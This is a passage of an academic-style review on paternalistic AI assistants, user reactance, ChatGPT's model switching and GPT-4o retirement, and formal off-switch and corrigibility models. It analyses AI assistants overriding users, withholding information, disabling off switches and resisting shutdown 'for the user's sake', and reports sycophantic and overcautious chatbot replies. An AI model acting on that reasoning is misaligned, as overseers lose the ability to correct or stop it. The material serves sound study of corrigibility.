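*Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) is a field study of AI assistants that act on people's behalf. Its 305 participants considered assistants that took more or less initiative in 23 everyday scenarios. They broadly accepted soft paternalism but consistently resisted fully autonomous assistants. "Soft" here seems to describe how much initiative the assistant takes, whereas in philosophy it concerns whether the person's choice is informed and voluntary.

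Participants resisted letting an assistant act on its own even though they did not always think this reduced their autonomy. Reactance, the urge to resist when a freedom feels threatened, can't easily explain this. People may have other reasons to keep an assistant from acting alone, such as wanting to catch its mistakes. If so, they might resist less as assistants become more reliable, whereas someone who objects to losing control would have no reason to.

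People don't necessarily want to do everything themselves either. In a companion study, *From Whether to How Much*, Mihale-Wilson (2025) asked 272 participants how much of a task they would hand over, again in 23 everyday scenarios. They most often chose to delegate part of it.

How much people care about having the final say depends on the decision. In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) ran three experiments in which participants chose between a human expert and an algorithm. Each either gave advice and left the final decision to the participant or made the decision for them, and each offered either a better or a worse result. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

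| Experiment | Participants | Average rating if the algorithm decides → if it only advises | Average rating if the algorithm promises the worse → the better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 211 | 3.49 → 3.99 | 2.57 → 4.97 (3% or 21% profit) |
| Investment of a real £1 | 210 | no significant difference | 3.07 → 5.11 (3% or 21% profit) |
| Imagined dating service | 210 | 2.66 → 4.36 | 2.89 → 4.19 (75% or 95% accurate match) |

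When participants imagined investing, control explained 1% to 2% of the variation in their preferences, while profit explained 20% to 26%. With real money, control had no detectable effect. For dating, control explained 13% to 15% and accuracy 8% to 10%. Ratings of the human expert followed the same pattern, so participants cared more about being able to say no than about whether a machine or a person decided.

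The comparison between control and results is partly arbitrary, because a sevenfold increase in profit is a stronger incentive than a rise in accuracy from 75% to 95%. But the effect of control on its own was more than three times as large for dating as for imagined investing. Schaap and colleagues suggest that people guard decisions that involve their identity and have no agreed measure of success. Ruth's decision about her email is more like one about dating than one about investing. She might let the assistant move her savings without asking, yet insist on deciding how to treat a manager who she thinks has humiliated her.

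### Commands, requests and reasons

An assistant's wording can provoke people even when the assistant leaves the decision to them. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) asked 158 people to imagine being about to break a resolution to change a habit. In one scenario, they had high blood pressure and had resolved to eat better, but now wanted fast food. They told this to a chatbot, which replied in one of three styles. It could command them to eat vegetables, politely ask whether they had considered something lighter, or let its disapproval slip out and then correct itself.

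| Rating on a seven-point scale | Command | Polite suggestion | Slip and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |

The command made people angrier than the polite suggestion did (by 0.70 standard deviations) and gave them a stronger sense of threat (by 0.77). The slip had similar effects, perhaps because people could tell what the chatbot had started to say. These differences are sizeable, but even people who got the command were only mildly angry on average.

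The chatbot was holding people to a resolution they had supposedly made themselves, and its commands still annoyed them. Ruth might therefore also resist an assistant that holds her angry emails at her own request, although the request gives it a much better justification. Reminding her of her request would probably work better than ordering her to wait.

Politeness has drawbacks. Participants found the polite chatbot unsurprising and sometimes boring, and Cox and colleagues cite a study in which people exercised harder with a rude robot than with a polite one. In another study they cite, adding "but you are free" to a direct request made it less threatening, and more people complied than with either a direct request alone or a polite one. The phrase would help Ruth's assistant only if Ruth really were free to refuse.

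Giving a reason can help as well, though less reliably. Heatherly and colleagues asked 500 Americans to imagine that a smart thermostat from their utility company sent a message saying it might, would or must change the temperature, or had already changed it. The new temperature was either within the range they preferred on a cold winter day or two degrees below it. Half the messages also gave the temperature, humidity and wind outside. Commanding language, a temperature outside the preferred range and a missing reason all raised reactance. When the new temperature was too low, participants who had read about the weather showed less reactance and were more willing to accept the change. Even a reason that falls well short of a full justification may therefore make an unwelcome decision easier to accept.

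By contrast, the earlier survey *Exploring Peoples’ Perception of Autonomy and Reactance in Everyday AI Interactions* (Sankaran, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that explaining an AI's suggestions had no significant overall effect on how much autonomy people perceived or how much reactance they expected. The survey showed 328 people videos of someone using eight fictional AI applications, and half of the participants saw versions that explained their suggestions. For car navigation, explanations raised perceived autonomy by about half a point on a five-point scale and lowered reactance by about 0.36 points. For automatic climate control at home, they raised reactance by about a quarter of a point.

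The two thermostat results may be compatible. In the later experiment, the reason helped people accept a temperature they would not have chosen. In the survey, the temperature was not chosen to conflict with each participant's preferences, and the measure of reactance included irritation at a system that points out the obvious. Explaining a change that nobody minds can be just another interruption. But a driver who learns that a road is closed can use that to decide whether to take the detour. Ruth could also use the fact that the slides credit her, but she already knows she is angry and won't appreciate being told.

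### Being told what you are about to do

An assistant that predicts what Ruth will regret might tell her its prediction and leave the decision to her, but people may change their behaviour when they learn what an AI expects of them. Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, tested this with the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. They trained an AI on about 15,700 earlier decisions to predict from a person's age, education and similar details whether they would give away up to a quarter of the money, between a quarter and a half, or more than half.

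The experiment had 754 participants. Those who saw no prediction gave away 35.8% on average, and those who saw one gave 31.5%. For another group, an earlier participant acted as a human overseer and decided whether to pass the prediction on. This group gave 31.1%, so human oversight did not remove the effect. Participants whose overseer withheld the prediction gave the least, about 29%, though the difference from those who received it was not statistically significant.

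Compared with people who saw no prediction, those who saw one gave less within the predicted range but did not, on average, move further outside it. This is hard to explain as simple defiance of the prediction. People who never saw their prediction can't have been defying it, though they may have resented the overseer's decision. The best evidence for reactance is that participants with a strong general tendency towards it did fall below the range predicted for them.

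The effect is small, but it complicates the idea that an AI can respect people by telling them what it expects them to regret and letting them decide. If the assistant tells Ruth that she will have changed her mind by morning, she may become a little more determined not to, which could make an otherwise accurate prediction wrong.

### Overrides that people do not notice

People can resist being overruled only if they notice it. In *Technology Paternalism and the Reactance Deficit*, 137 participants shopped for a T-shirt in an online store with a budgeting app. Depending on the group, the app did nothing, nudged them, or restricted their choice reversibly, irreversibly or secretly. Participants gave their reactions right after shopping and again after learning how AI can influence such decisions. The results suggest that people may have difficulty reacting against even highly paternalistic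 systems, which the study calls a reactance deficit.

A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that people accept what an assistant does. Ruth would argue far less with an assistant that secretly filtered her inbox than with one that openly refused to send her replies, although by Cholbi's ranking the filter wrongs her more. Developers who judged the two assistants by how often users objected would conclude that the filter was the better design.

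Hiding the override may only delay resistance. If Ruth discovers in March that the assistant has been filtering her mail since January, it has already made two months of choices for her, and she has reason to wonder what else it has hidden. The T-shirt study could test only a milder case, in which people learned about the app's influence minutes after buying a shirt.

### How far imagined reactions can be trusted

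These experiments probably understate how angry people get when an AI stops them from doing something they want to do now, because nearly all of them used imagined situations. In the chatbot study, participants only pretended to want fast food, so they gave up nothing when told to eat vegetables. Sankaran and colleagues' participants watched someone else use the applications and rated statements about how "the user" might feel. None of them had been about to do something that mattered to them, as Ruth is when she orders the assistant to send her email.

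Studies of imagined choices may also overstate how much people care about control in routine matters. When Schaap and colleagues replaced imaginary investments with a real £1, the small effect of control disappeared. But nobody could lose much, and a person who lets an algorithm invest £1 might still refuse to let it invest their pension. The result shows that imagined and real choices can differ, but not that people stop caring about control when the stakes are real.

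One study of real behaviour, cited by Heatherly and colleagues, supports giving people a choice. A smart thermostat learned its users' habits and offered them a choice of three schedules. Over three months, it used an estimated 4.7% less energy than thermostats that people programmed by hand, and 12.4% less than the Nest thermostat, which offered no such choice.

The experiments are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how many people would rebel. Participants in the same imaginary situation responded differently to a command than to a suggestion, and this difference is likely to carry over to real life better than the exact ratings. The behavior of ChatGPT's users helps show how far people go when they lose something they care about.

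### ChatGPT's users and the models chosen for them

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that many users found unusually warm, with GPT-5. The Greek newspaper To Vima reports that an April update had made GPT-4o so flattering that people baited it into absurd compliments, and that by August the media were reporting on users with delusions. One protest on Reddit got 10,000 upvotes, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Its writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. OpenAI soon restored the model for paying subscribers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT would begin showing which model was answering.

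In September 2025, users noticed that ChatGPT sometimes answered with a different model from the one they had picked. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch to a more careful model when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said the system decided separately for each message, the switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder notes that OpenAI had earlier described such switching as a safeguard for moments of acute distress, a much narrower category.

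Users objected to losing control and to not being told. In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, Nield quotes one user's complaint about "silent overrides" and adds that nobody could turn the system off. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a subscriber complained of paying for GPT-4o but being unable to keep a chat on it.

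This is the closest of the three ChatGPT cases to an override. The user had stated a wish by picking a model, and an automated system overrode it, apparently for the user's benefit. A person in crisis might not be choosing voluntarily, so soft paternalism could justify switching models for them. But many people discuss a bereavement or a divorce without being in crisis, and a system that reacts to the topic switches models for them too.

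**Retiring GPT-4o.** OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It acknowledged that some users preferred the model's warmth, and said newer models offered more ways to adjust their personality. It also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

OpenAI did not say how many people its 0.1% figure represented, and press estimates differ by a factor of eight. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI retires ChatGPT-4o, leaving loyal users grappling with loss* estimates about 100,000 people by assuming that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users, which is far too few. ContentGrip's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o amid backlash over AI emotional dependency* gives 800,000, which implies a more realistic 800 million users. The true number also depends on whether OpenAI's percentage was of daily or weekly users, so several hundred thousand is a reasonable guess.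 Only paying subscribers had regained access to GPT-4o, so its share among people who could choose it was probably well above 0.1%.

More than 20,000 people signed a petition against the retirement of GPT-4o. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) attributes part of the backlash to the newer model's colder personality. Some users depended on GPT-4o for daily routines or company, and one woman had held an online wedding with it. The Decoder reports that a Syracuse University researcher found clear emotional attachment in about 27% of the posts from the campaign to keep the model. The other posts may have come from people who felt attached without saying so, or who wanted to keep a product they used.

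This time OpenAI did not give way. Whether the retirement was paternalistic depends on OpenAI's motive. In its announcement, the company mentioned low usage and its wish to focus on newer models, but not users' welfare. It even promised to treat "adults like adults". But it was also facing lawsuits over what ChatGPT had told vulnerable people.

In those lawsuits, the plaintiffs complained that the chatbot had agreed with users too readily. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarizes a motion filed in November 2025 that describes eight cases, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. A court in San Francisco has since coordinated twelve cases. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), the plaintiffs allege a "sycophantic design", meaning that ChatGPT confirmed delusions and endorsed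 suicidal thoughts because its makers had built it to please users.

OpenAI disputes this. It denied responsibility for the death of Adam Raine, 16, and blamed misuse of ChatGPT (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*). In April 2026, a federal judge allowed another suit to continue, over a man who killed his mother and himself. The ruling was about whether two cases over the same events could run side by side, not whether ChatGPT had caused the deaths (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). On October 14, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

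A victim-support group, the Human Line Project, has collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model for more than a year, so this does not show that it was more dangerous per user than other models. The petition also doesn't contradict the lawsuits, because GPT-4o's agreeableness may have comforted most of the people who signed the petition and still have been disastrous for someone losing touch with reality. Most philosophers would allow an AI to contradict such a user or stop helping them, but a company that removes a model takes it away from everyone else too.

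**Changing the tone.** On March 3, 2026, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's most-used model. The company admits in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) that the previous version, GPT-5.2 Instant, could seem overbearing and make "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". For instance, when a user asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, the old model began by assuring them that they weren't broken.

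Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor* reports that users on Reddit felt "infantilized" by a chatbot that assumed they were panicking when they only wanted information. Some cancelled their subscriptions. The model answered the question about San Francisco at length, so it did not override anyone, but people still resented the assumption that they were fragile, much as Shiffrin's account of paternalism would predict.

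In OpenAI's other example, the old model was asked to help with the trajectory of a very long bow shot, and it first explained at length that it couldn't help anyone hit a real target. That caution was meant to protect other people, so it was not paternalism, though users complained that both habits were preachy.

| | Who decided | What users lost | Could they undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching models | OpenAI set the rule and an automated system applied it | the model they had picked, for one message at a time | no |
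| Retiring GPT-4o | OpenAI | the model altogether, within ChatGPT | no, though protests had reversed the first attempt |
| Tone of GPT-5.2 Instant | the model, as OpenAI had trained it | no options, but it assumed they were distressed | partly, by changing the tone in the settings |

These cases show how people react when a company manages them through an AI. They may react differently to an AI that works out for itself what a particular person would want and then acts against that person's orders, which no model did in these cases. OpenAI decided to retire GPT-4o, and the automatic switching applied a company policy to individual messages. Only the tone came from a model's own responses, and those responses were based on guesses about people's feelings but didn't stop anyone from doing anything.

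The complaints are also a biased sample. Satisfied users rarely start petitions, and people who never noticed the switching had no reason to complain. OpenAI's reversal in August 2025 may have encouraged the later protest by showing users that they could get a model back. That would fit the theory that people resist hardest when they think they can succeed.

### When Ruth would resist

Applied to Ruth's email, the evidence suggests quite different reactions to assistants that all want to spare her the same regret.

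| What the assistant does | Her likely reaction | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| suggests waiting and leaves the decision to her | she accepts the advice or ignores it | Mihale-Wilson; Cox and colleagues |
| shows her the slides, holds the email for ten minutes and lets her send it sooner | mild annoyance, less if the slides are news to her | Heatherly and colleagues |
| tells her to calm down, then sends the email | irritation, although she got her way | Cox and colleagues; complaints about GPT-5.2 Instant |
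| refuses to send it and offers no way round | anger, and attempts to send it by other means | Mihale-Wilson; protests over GPT-4o |
| pretends that it has sent the email | none until she finds out | *Technology Paternalism and the Reactance Deficit* |

The evidence is strongest for tone, which researchers have tested in dozens of experiments with consistent but modest results. There is also good evidence that being able to say no matters, though how much it matters varies with the subject. People seem most willing to accept an assistant that pursues a goal they share, gives them useful information and lets them undo what it does. The evidence on secrecy is weaker and comes mainly from one small experiment and complaints from users who found out.

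Resistance also depends on who seems to benefit. Heatherly and colleagues cite an experiment with a robotic washing machine in which people showed less reactance when the machine's goals matched their own. Some ChatGPT subscribers suspected that OpenAI was switching them to inferior models, and a company facing lawsuits has an obvious interest in cautious answers. Ruth might forgive a refusal if she believed it was for her sake, but not if she thought it protected the assistant's developer. Because she can't see the assistant's motives, she may distrust even sincere concern.

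The assistant has a stronger case for stopping Ruth when an action could do her more harm. But people also react more strongly when they lose a freedom that matters to them, and the decisions that can ruin a career or a marriage are often the ones they most want to make for themselves. If an AI overrides only important decisions, it will overrule Ruth less often, but she will resist harder when it does.

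## Why a well-meaning AI may resist correction

When Ruth's assistant refuses to send her email, she can argue with it, but she can also change its settings, switch it off, or ask its developer to retrain it. A corrigible AI would accept these corrections, but an AI may resist them without being selfish or malicious.

But nearly every goal gives an AI a reason to stay switched on. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same is true when the goal is Ruth's welfare. An assistant that expects to save her from sending a dozen more emails she would regret can't do so while it is off, so it has a reason, for her sake, to prevent her from turning it off.

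Russell and three colleagues proposed removing this reason to resist by making the AI unsure what people want. It would then treat someone's attempt to switch it off as a sign that it was about to do something wrong. The idea works in a simple model, but the AI's reason to accept being switched off weakens as it learns more about what people want, and may disappear if it learns something false.

### The off-switch game

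Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagine a robot that is considering a single action. The action is worth U to a person, where U can be positive or negative. The person knows U, but the robot can only estimate it. The robot wants nothing except to get the person as much value as possible. It moves first and has three options:

- it can act at once and bypass the person, for instance by disabling its off switch, which is worth U;
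- it can propose the action and wait, and the person then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0;
- it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

In the model of Milli and colleagues, the robot received orders and could disobey them, but here it decides whether the person has any say in what it does.

Let p(U) be the probability that the person allows an action worth U. The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the value it expects from waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

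Δ = E[p(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E stands for the average over everything the robot thinks possible.

A rational person allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative, so waiting yields U or 0, whichever is larger. Acting at once yields U, and switching itself off yields 0. Since waiting is at least as good as either alternative in every case, it is also at least as good on average, so Δ is never negative. Δ is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, even if it is 99% sure that the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a theorem in decision theory that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

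Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth 10. Acting at once is worth 10, and waiting is worth 10 times the probability that the person allows the action. The robot has nothing to learn from the person's decision, so if there is any chance that the person will stop it by mistake, waiting is worth less than 10 and the robot bypasses them.

Most real cases lie between these extremes, with a robot that is somewhat unsure and a person who sometimes errs. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to wait is

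Δ = σ² × r − |μ| × c

Here r measures how much more readily the person allows an action as its value rises, and c is the probability that the person overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from the person's knowledge. The second is what it would lose if the person's interventions were unrelated to U. More uncertainty raises the first term, and a more erratic person lowers it. The self-driving car with a toddler on board is near the bad extreme, where the first term is small, because there is little uncertainty about what the car should do and the toddler's button presses are little evidence of whether it is doing it.

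An AI that aims at idealized preferences can be close to that extreme even when the person is a competent adult. If the assistant expects Ruth to reach for the switch whether or not a better-informed Ruth would approve, it learns nothing when she does, as with her repeated orders to send the email.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible about what people want, because a robot that knows nothing about this can't help them. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

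### Booking a hotel for Alice

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) retells an example from Russell's book *Human Compatible*. Alice's AI assistant, Rob, is deciding whether to book her an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely.

On average, the booking is worth 10, so Rob would rather book than do nothing. But it can also ask. There is a 60% chance that Alice would like the hotel, in which case it is worth 30 to her on average, and a 40% chance that she would dislike it, in which case it is worth −20. If she answers correctly, Rob books only when she would like the hotel, so asking is worth

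0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18

Asking is better than booking at once by 8, which is the expected cost of the bad bookings that it prevents.

Suppose that Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, either refusing a hotel she would like or approving one she would dislike. When she errs, Rob loses the good bookings and makes the bad ones, which are worth 0.4 × (−20) = −8. Asking is then worth

(1 − ε) × 18 + ε × (−8) = 18 − 26ε

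This is more than 10 as long as ε is below 8/26, or about 31%, so Rob will consult Alice even if she gets almost a third of such questions wrong.

Then Rob reads Alice's past bookings and learns more about her taste. It now estimates that the hotel is worth between −5 and 25 to her. The average is still 10, but the chance that she would dislike the hotel has fallen to one in six, and in that case it would be worth −2.5 to her on average. If Alice errs with probability ε, asking her is worth about 10.4 − 10.8ε, so Rob now asks only if she errs less than about 4% of the time.

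| What Rob thinks the hotel is worth | Booking at once | Asking | Rob asks if Alice errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 − 26ε | 31% of the time |
| −5 to 25 | 10 | 10.4 − 10.8ε | 4% of the time |
| 5 to 15 | 10 | 10 − 10ε | never |
| −10 to 90 (Neth's own variant) | 40 | 40.5 − 41ε | 1.2% of the time |

Alice is as reliable as before. Rob has stopped asking because it knows more about her, so it can learn less from her answer and the risk that she will answer wrongly matters more. In the third row, Rob is sure that she will like the hotel, so it books without asking her if there is any chance she would refuse by mistake.

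The result also holds if Alice makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, as people probably do, instead of erring at the same rate ε for every hotel. Suppose that she is noisily rational and approves a hotel worth 10 to her about 73% of the time and one worth 30 about 95% of the time. With the widest range of −40 to 60, asking her would be worth about 16.5, compared with 10 for booking at once. After Rob has narrowed the range to between −5 and 25, asking is worth only about 8.4, so Rob books without asking.

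Rob may even overrule Alice when it thinks she is probably right. Suppose that she errs 10% of the time and that Rob, with its narrower range, asks her anyway. She says no. Rob calculates a 64% chance that she would dislike the hotel, in which case booking it would leave her only 2.5 worse off on average. But if she is mistaken, she will miss something worth 12.5. Rob therefore still values the booking at about 2.9 and goes ahead. An assistant that reasoned this way about Ruth's email could admit that she probably knew best and still hold the email back, because it thought that sending it by mistake would harm her far more than a night's delay.

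### The problem of fully updated deference

People want their assistants to learn about them, so we would expect a successful product to stop asking, as Rob did. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes how an AI that defers to people because they know something it doesn't will stop deferring once it has learned what they can teach it.

Arbital starts with a case in which an AI should defer to its programmers. The AI thinks that one of three goals is right and that its programmers know which. When it begins to pursue the first goal, it sees them reach for the off switch, so it infers that the right goal is the second or the third. It could pursue a compromise between those two, but suppose that this would achieve only 40% of what is possible under either. If the AI shuts down, the programmers will pursue the right goal themselves. They will achieve only 60%, because they are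 less capable than the AI at almost everything, but this is more than the compromise would achieve, so the AI should let them switch it off.

But the AI could instead avoid shutdown, find out which of the two goals is right, and pursue that goal itself. If this achieves 90%, it beats both the compromise and shutting down. The AI was deferring only because it did not know which goal was right, and shutting down is rarely the best way to find out.

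Rob has the same option. If Alice errs 10% of the time and Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −40 and 60 to her, asking her and obeying is worth 15.4. If her diary reveals whether she would like the hotel, Rob can read it and decide for itself, which is worth 18. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot in their game can learn about U only from the person at the switch, and that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore requires three things for deference. The AI's uncertainty must be well calibrated, the person's interventions must be informative, and the AI must have no other way to learn what the person wants. An AI that can read someone's mail, diary and purchase history doesn't meet the third condition.

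The AI could start to resist before it finishes learning what people want. If it can foresee that it will one day know this and be able to provide it, then shutting it down today would deprive them of that benefit. Arbital concludes that a sufficiently intelligent AI would behave from the start much as if it had already learned everything. By this argument, Ruth's assistant could admit that it does not understand her yet and still refuse to be switched off because it soon will.

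Making the AI believe that it can never learn the right goal by observation would not keep it deferring to people. The AI defers only if it thinks that what people do depends on which goal is right, and in that case it can learn the goal by watching them. Otherwise, it will average over the goals it considers possible and pursue the result as if it were a fixed goal.

An AI that kept deferring would have to believe that its own reasoning about the goal would end up wrong, even after it had taken this belief into account. Arbital compares this to a puzzle called Death in Damascus. Death, who predicts people extremely well, tells a man that he will die in whichever city he chooses, so any decision gives him a reason to change it. Arbital suggests that a theory of how to decide in such cases might help, but leaves the problem open.

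### Does it matter if the AI is right?

One reply is that an AI that has learned correctly doesn't need an off switch. If Rob knows that Alice will love the hotel, she loses nothing when Rob books it without asking. If an AI can do more for people by staying on, switching it off would be a mistake by their own standards.

Russell gave a version of this reply in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, which appears in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He argued that an AI could become certain of a very bad goal only if its designers had assigned the right goal zero probability at the start. If they had left out only the exactly right goal, and the AI settled on one that gave people 99.9% of what they could have had, people would probably still be far better off than without the AI. Until it settled on a goal, the AI would act cautiously, ask permission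 and keep observing.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence that would settle its doubts, which may be well before it is certain. He also thinks that any learning rule people now know how to write would lead the AI to a goal very far from what they value. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Its best guess is blue, and when its programmers try to shut it down, it decides to fight back. They argue that it should give way, because it isn't sure of the colour and they would probably use the right one. It asks them their favourite colour, and once they say red, it no longer has a reason to give way.

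The blog concludes that the two men disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of people that nothing can correct. Earlier results give some reason to think it could. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't reveal which of someone's choices are mistakes, so an AI with unlimited data about Ruth would still depend on the assumptions its designers gave it. Russell's figure of 99.9% depends on a small error in the model causing only a small loss. That may be true of hotels, but it is less clear when the model leaves out something people care about, such as having a choice.

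Like the model of Milli and colleagues, the off-switch game leaves out any value Alice places on being consulted. The hotel is worth the same to her whether she approved it or Rob disabled its switch and booked it. Including even a small value for consultation could change Rob's decision. If Alice errs 10% of the time and Rob has the narrower range, any value above about 0.7 would make Rob ask her and accept her answer. But Rob could also misjudge that value.

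### When the model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines an AI that has an error in its model of people and doesn't know it. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider theory that includes the off-switch game.) The AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one. To make the example concrete, suppose that the risky action is noisy, that it is worth 2 to a person who doesn't mind noise and −50 to one who does, and that both kinds of person are equally common.

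There is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error. The faulty AI accounts for the fact that noise matters to some people, but it adds 52 where it should subtract 52. It therefore values the risky action at 2 for someone who doesn't mind noise and at 54 for someone who does. Both values are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever anyone tells it.

The faulty AI can still learn. Its average estimate for the risky action starts at 28. If the person protests, the AI correctly infers that she minds noise, but its estimate rises to 54, so her protest gives it more reason to continue. The AI has learned exactly what kind of person she is, but it draws the wrong conclusion about what is good for her.

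The faulty AI also disobeys an order to shut down, because it rates shutting down at 0 and carrying on at 54. One time in twenty, the AI is faulty and the person minds noise, so she loses 50. These cases lower the average result by 2.5. Since the AI can never achieve a result above 2, she expects to lose by using it, whatever orders she gives.

Carey explains why the guarantee of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues doesn't apply. The guarantee assumes that the AI's beliefs about the person are the right ones given the evidence. That assumption fails when the AI's model of the person is wrong, and more evidence may not bring its beliefs any closer to the truth. The travel assistant that couldn't represent Ruth's fear of flying would likewise interpret her attempt to switch it off as another mistake.

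Milli and colleagues' test for missing features wouldn't catch every such error. Carey imagines an AI that cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. During the trial period, it sees the person choose what looks like the same action every time, predicts this perfectly and passes. It then performs the bad action indefinitely, which means it never shuts down if shutting down was the good action.

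Carey argues that people have off switches for when everything else has failed, in response to the claim that a correct AI needs no off switch. A switch that works only if the programmers have made no serious mistakes is of little use then. Carey therefore wants a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can check line by line and that overrides the rest of the AI.

Such a module would help a great deal in the noisy example, because the person could order the safe action and then order a shutdown. This would earn 1 with a sound AI and 0 with a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty AI can avoid the situations in which people can shut it down, it will, and the person again expects to lose.

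Carey considers two ways of rewarding an AI for letting people shut it down. If the reward is large, the AI will shut down even when it is working properly. If the reward exactly matches what it would have earned by continuing, it should be indifferent to shutdown, but then even a tiny advantage can determine what it does. For example, it might take the shutdown button apart to use the parts for something else. Later designs try to avoid these problems by not relying on the AI's uncertainty to make it defer.

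### When the AI knows something the person does not

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything that matters about the proposed action. Ruth doesn't, because her assistant has seen the slides and she hasn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) gives each side some private information and finds that an AI may then avoid shutdown even if it has exactly the person's goals and the person reasons without error.

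In their main example, someone wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has some code for deleting the files, which works on only one of the versions, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. If nobody runs the code, the result is worth 0. Otherwise it is worth:

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
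|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Her computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | 5 |

Suppose the AI always asks before it runs the code. If she has version 1.0, she faces an even chance of 3 or −5, so she says no. If she has version 2.0, she faces an even chance of −1 or 5, so she says yes. The average result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

They can do better if the AI runs the older code without asking and consults her only about the newer code. She then knows from the question that the code is for version 2.0, and can allow it only if it suits her computer. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Under the best plan for both of them, the AI bypasses her half the time, because this makes its questions more informative.

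If the person knows everything that the AI knows, the AI can always defer to her without loss, and if the AI knows everything that she knows, it never needs to defer. Garber and colleagues show that giving the person more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if the person can see only the first digit of her version number, the AI always asks, and the average result is 1. If she can see the whole number, the best plan is for the AI to run one of its two types of code without asking. This raises the average to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the AI still asked every time. Her extra knowledge lets the pair coordinate in a new way, which happens to involve fewer questions. Giving the AI less information can also make it ask less.

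Better communication can also backfire. If the AI can tell the person everything it has observed, it can always let her decide. But if it can send only a limited number of messages, allowing it one more can change it from always waiting for her decision to almost never waiting. And if the person infers nothing from the AI's asking her, giving her more information can make the results worse, so an AI aiming for good results could have a reason to withhold information from her.

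Garber and colleagues constructed these examples to show what is possible, so the examples don't show how often anything similar happens in practice. The AI's behaviour in them is also, by definition, the best for the person's payoff, but Garber and colleagues argue that a payoff function may not capture everything someone wants. The woman with the files might accept an average payoff of 1 instead of 1.75 if the AI never ran code on her computer without asking.

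In Ruth's case the remedy is simple, because the assistant can show her the slides and let her decide. But it may also be relying on patterns in ten years of her mail, which it can't convey in a short message. It would then know things relevant to her decision that she couldn't easily take in, and that can give an AI a reason to act without her.

### How much the guarantee assumes

Even when the AI's model of the person is sound, the original result depends on how the AI makes decisions. Neth first objects that the AI might not value learning. The theorem about free information holds for an agent that maximizes expected value and is certain that it will revise its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. An AI that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to ask, because the answer could be misleading. In complex problems, exact revision also requires more computation than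 any realistic AI can do. And an AI that sees even a small chance of revising its beliefs wrongly will sometimes expect to do better by refusing free information.

Designers could build only AIs that maximize expected value, but Neth points out that many people are cautious about worst cases and may want their assistants to be cautious too.

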